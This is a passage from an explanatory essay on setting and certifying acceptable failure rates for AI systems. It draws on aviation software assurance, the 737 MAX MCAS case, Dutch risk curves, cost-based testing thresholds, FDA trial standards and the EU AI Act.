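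This doesn't work for design mistakes in software, which are present in every copy from the start. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, and lets manufacturers use "development assurance" instead. Engineers write down every requirement, check that the requirements are complete, trace each one to the code and verify that the design keeps any fault from spreading. The more severe the possible failure, the stricter this process has to be.

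Levy and Perl (2026) report in *Bounding the Black Box* that no crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178, the main standard for this process. However, a process's good record is only indirect evidence about a new product. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded in all n attempts, and nobody had a prior view of how good it was, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, far too low for an airliner. The calculation also assumes that someone could tell that the first ten products had met their targets.

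In 2011 they criticized the standard for requiring a failure rate that nobody could demonstrate and then accepting weaker evidence. They preferred a less strict requirement at first and an open political decision about how much risk to accept. Defenders of the standard had concluded instead that if nobody can demonstrate such a rate, regulators are right to rely on the process. The safety record supports the defenders, but it comes from an industry that changes its designs slowly and investigates every crash.

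Development assurance is also harder to apply to AI. An engineer can trace a requirement to lines of ordinary code, but not to the billions of numbers inside a neural network. The airliner approach therefore transfers best to the software around a model, including its permissions, fallbacks and independent limits on what it can do.

### The 737 MAX

The airliner rule depends on someone rating the severity of each failure correctly. Boeing got this wrong for MCAS, software on the 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False sensor readings activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed near Jakarta in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The same thing happened in March 2019 on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed and killed 157.

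Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major". The rule permits a major failure about once per 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and allows a single fault to cause it. MCAS relied on a single sensor. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out that design, whatever the sensor's failure rate, because the rule does not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure.

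The "major" rating depended on pilots responding quickly. According to ThePrint, Boeing assumed that they would recognise the problem within one second and react within three more. The day before the Lion Air crash, a crew on another flight took three minutes and 40 seconds to stop MCAS. The crew that crashed never worked out what was happening. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that the assumptions about the crew's response were incorrect and inconsistent with the rating.

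Boeing also analysed too mild a failure of MCAS. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that Boeing's engineers considered only a three-second activation, not repeated activations or the furthest the system could move the tail. The investigators found that the FAA had delegated the entire MCAS safety assessment to Boeing. The low rating depended on an untested assumption about pilots, and because the rating was low, the rule required less of the analysis that could have exposed the mistake.

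MCAS did what its designers had specified, but the specification was dangerous, so the crashes don't contradict the good record of certified software. An AI operator could make a similar mistake by rating the deletion of a storage volume as minor on the assumption that people can undo it. At Railway, people could undo only deletions made through the dashboard.

After the crashes, the NTSB made recommendations about the assumptions manufacturers make about pilots. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to verify that a warning will appear, that the crew will recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. It also says that nobody can yet put a useful probability on crew error, so the analysis may treat a response that passes these checks as successful. An AI operator can plant errors, as Anthropic did, and use the share that reviewers catch instead of assuming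 that they will succeed.

### Limits on the whole distribution

Even if each failure mode stays within its own limit, a system with hundreds of rare ones could cause disasters too often. Regulators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites have therefore set limits on the whole distribution of outcomes, using the kind of curve that Kaplan and Garrick recommended.

The Netherlands long used a guideline for accidents that kill people living near such a site. If F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, then for 10 or more deaths

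F(N) ≤ 0.001 / N²

| Deaths in one accident | Highest frequency per year |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 billion |

The guideline requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times rarer, so it is stricter about large accidents than a limit on average deaths would be. For example, a site passes if its only possible accident kills 10 people and happens 0.9 times per 100,000 years, which averages 0.00009 deaths a year. A site whose only possible accident kills 100 people and happens 1.5 times per 10 million years fails, although its average is only a sixth as high.

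The Dutch guideline makes sense only if one disaster with 100 deaths is worse than ten accidents with 10 deaths each. It may be worse, because a disaster can overwhelm hospitals or destroy a whole community. But a regulator who applied the guideline strictly could choose an option that kills more people on average, which is Thoma's objection to caution about single cases.

The same method can separate Systems A, B and C from the start of this discussion, which all lose 0.1 units per task on average. Suppose an operator requires the probability of losing x or more to be at most 0.1/x. All three systems exactly meet this limit. If the limit is 0.1/x² instead, System A still passes, but System B exceeds the limit by a factor of 10 and System C by a factor of 1,000. The exponent expresses how much the operator wants to avoid large losses, and testing cannot determine what it should be.

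A limit for each site or company can also miss risks that add up or failures that are shared. Ten plants that each meet the Dutch limit can together have ten times as many large accidents as the limit allows for one plant. The problem is worse with AI, because 1,000 companies that each limit their own losses may all rely on the same model and fail together. A limit therefore has to apply to the model as well as to each company that uses it.

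### Working out the threshold from costs

Instead of starting with an acceptable failure rate, a decision-maker can compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. One is to release an unsafe system, and the other is to delay a safe one. Suppose the first mistake costs L times as much as the second, and let P be the probability that the system is unsafe, given all the evidence. The expected cost of releasing it is P × L, and the expected cost of delaying it is 1 − P. Releasing is better, or at least no worse, when

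P / (1 − P) ≤ 1 / L

If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the odds that the system is unsafe must be no higher than 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%, before it is released.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how many tests this rule requires. Each test without a failure multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − u)/(1 − s), where u is the rate at which an unsafe system causes harm and s is the rate for an acceptable one. Kaur assumes even starting odds and sets s to half of u. The last column of the table extends the calculation to L = 1,000.

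| Harm rate of an unsafe system | Clean tests needed, L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 915 | 1,372 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 9,204 | 13,806 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 92,097 | 138,145 |

A harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many tests, but a tenfold increase in L, the loss from a wrong release, adds only a fixed number, about 457 in the top row. The difficulty of estimating L is therefore no excuse for not testing, since an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten changes the number of tests needed at L = 100 by only half.

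The other assumptions can matter just as much. If an acceptable system causes harm at a tenth of the unsafe rate instead of half, 509 clean tests are enough in the top row for L = 100, because the two kinds of system are easier to tell apart. Under the original assumption of half, the developer needs 138 more clean tests to offset one failure.

The tests also have to be independent, but safety benchmarks often contain many variations of the same prompt. In Kaur's example, the prompts come in groups of 25, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Each prompt then provides about 29% as much information as an independent one, so the developer would need roughly 3,100 prompts instead of 915. And if the tests don't resemble real use, passing every one of them gives no upper bound on how often the system will cause harm.

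Better tests can reduce the number much more than longer ones. Suppose an expert team finds a dangerous behaviour in 90% of unsafe systems and reports one in 10% of acceptable systems. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If three separate teams find nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 729, which is more than enough for L = 100. But to know the 90% figure, the developer has to try the teams on a system known to be unsafe, and Kaur found that almost no laboratories publish such results.

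The harm from a mistake also depends on how the system is released. If a company starts with a few hundred users and can switch the system off, a wrong release does much less harm, so L is smaller and the company can reasonably start with less evidence. It then needs more evidence before each expansion. Waymo's gradual growth and Utah's phases follow this logic.

### Less strict trials for deadly diseases

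The same reasoning can justify a lower standard of proof. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm of approving a drug that doesn't work against the harm of rejecting one that does. A conventional trial allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass. For pancreatic cancer, which usually kills and has few good treatments, they calculated that the best figure was about 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the conventional 2.5%.

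People with pancreatic cancer lose much more if a regulator rejects or delays an effective drug than if they take one that doesn't work. A single approval threshold is therefore too strict for some patients and too lenient for others. The FDA already takes this into account, though without a formula.

Isakov and colleagues used data on how much harm each disease causes. Justifying lower standards for an AI system in the same way would require evidence of how much people lose by waiting, such as the number of patients who miss an eye examination, and not just a company's claim that the system is urgently needed. The drug calculation also leaves out some effects of a lenient rule. If ineffective drugs pass more easily, companies have less reason to develop good ones, and patients may take a useless drug instead of joining a trial of a better one.

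### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl propose a procedure that separates the political decision from the technical one. First, a public authority announces the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. Then a statistical test places an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate, without access to its internal workings. The system passes only if that bound is no higher than the acceptable rate.

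Announcing the acceptable failure rate in advance is a good idea because the developer can't adjust it after seeing the results, and people who may be harmed can argue about it before the system is used. The test is much less convincing for very rare failures. Levy and Perl illustrate the test with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure per billion hours, borrowed from aviation. They describe the example as a proof of concept and report no results from certifying a real product.

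One method changes an image slightly many times and records the network's confidence in the wrong answer it rates highest. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and uses the curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. A probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the centre of the curve, but a sample of a few thousand scores will rarely include any beyond four. The estimate therefore depends on the shape of the curve's tail, where there is no data.

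The method's estimates for small networks were within 1% of the exactly calculated values. That is accurate enough to check a limit of 5%, but not a limit of one in a billion, which is 10 million times smaller than a 1% error. The method's last step uses Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. For a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, the formula requires about 2.3 quintillion images. Processing them at a billion images a second would take 73 years.

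Levy and Perl acknowledge several limits. When they added typing errors to text, language models' scores often weren't normally distributed, so the formal guarantee no longer held, but the estimates were still close to the truth. Random sampling could also miss a small group of inputs that cause a catastrophe. Their procedure looks most useful for fairly common failures in systems with one narrow task, such as reading a particular kind of image.

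*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, October 2026) addresses a different problem, how to certify an agent that can keep trying. It considers tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. Because the whole task is so hard, evaluators often start the agent at each step separately. For example, an agent might get ten attempts at each of four steps and fail them all.

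What that record proves depends on whether the agent loses its progress when it fails. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, evaluators can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps the steps it has already completed, they can say the same for only 10 attempts. An evaluator who reports only that the agent failed every test leaves out the most important information, which is whether the agent kept its progress.

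The result also assumes that the agent is never more likely to succeed in real use than it was in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that their test cannot check this. Better instructions, a new tool or help from a person could each make the assumption false.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy in the instructions. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks and judge that the residual risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined in advance.

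The Act therefore requires thresholds but does not specify numbers. Levy and Perl point out that neither article specifies what kind of evidence is enough. This flexibility is reasonable, since no single number would suit both a hiring tool and an eye test. But a provider could choose an easy threshold, pass it and judge the remaining risk acceptable. How strict the law is in practice will depend on technical standards and on the bodies that enforce it.

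These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready.

The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on what it is for, not on how much damage it could do. A general coding agent with access to a company's only copy of its customer records would usually fall outside the high-risk category. The Act's requirements on accuracy and residual risk would then not apply, even though a single failure could put the company out of business.

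### Who should choose the acceptable rate

Developers know the most about their systems, but they don't bear all the costs of a mistake. Suppose that releasing an unsafe system would cause $10 million of harm, of which the developer would pay $1 million, and that a needless delay would cost $100,000. L, the ratio of the harm to the cost of delay, is then 100 for society but only 10 for the developer. With an unsafe harm rate of 1%, Kaur's method would let the developer stop after 458 clean tests, but would require 915 if all the harm to society were counted. A limit on damages, such as the $200 in Doctronic's terms of service, widens the gap if courts enforce it.

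If developers had to pay for the full harm, the two numbers would match, and the manufacturer of IDx-DR has accepted liability for its errors. Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and it doesn't help when nobody can prove what caused the harm.

Users can sometimes choose for themselves. A patient can ask a physician to review a renewal, and a company can keep human approval for its own database. But a pedestrian has no say in which cars are on the road, and a job applicant usually can't choose the employer's software. A public authority should set the limit for harms to people like these, after hearing from those who bear the risk. Operators and users could still set stricter limits, as doctors and patients can decline a drug that the FDA has approved.

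Whoever sets the limit must also decide whether it applies to each task or to the total harm over a period. A limit per task allows the total harm to grow with use. A limit on the yearly total prevents this, but it becomes stricter for each task as the service grows, even if the service is replacing people who make more mistakes. A regulator could use a limit per task to judge whether the system is better than the alternative, and a limit on daily losses to contain faults that affect many tasks at once.

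### When users or conditions change

A failure rate describes a system in a particular setting. Suppose a refund agent fails on 0.05% of domestic orders and 2% of foreign-currency orders, and its overall failure rate must stay below 0.1%. If 1% of orders are in a foreign currency, it fails on about 0.07% of all orders and passes. If the shop starts selling abroad and foreign-currency orders rise to 10% of the total, the failure rate rises to about 0.25%, which is over the limit. The software hasn't changed, so a rule that requires new tests only after an update would miss the problem.

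Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers had no reliable way to predict a program's failure rate in one setting from tests in another. Setting a separate failure-rate limit for each type of request would partly solve this, because a change in the mix of requests doesn't affect the failure rate within each type. Separate limits wouldn't help with new types of request, for which Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that detects when conditions have moved outside the certified range and switches the system to a safe fallback. Such a monitor could miss the change, just as the Danish eye-screening software missed unreadable images.

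After an update, a developer can combine the methods of Kaur and of Littlewood and Strigini to estimate roughly how much testing to repeat. If the last ten updates were all safe, the probability that the next one is safe is 11/12, so the odds that it is unsafe start at 1 to 11 instead of even. For an unsafe harm rate of 1% and L = 100, the developer then needs 439 clean tests instead of 915. The smaller number is justified only if the new update is similar to the earlier ones and someone has checked that those really were safe. For a new model or a new tool with access to payments, the developer would have to run the full number of tests again.
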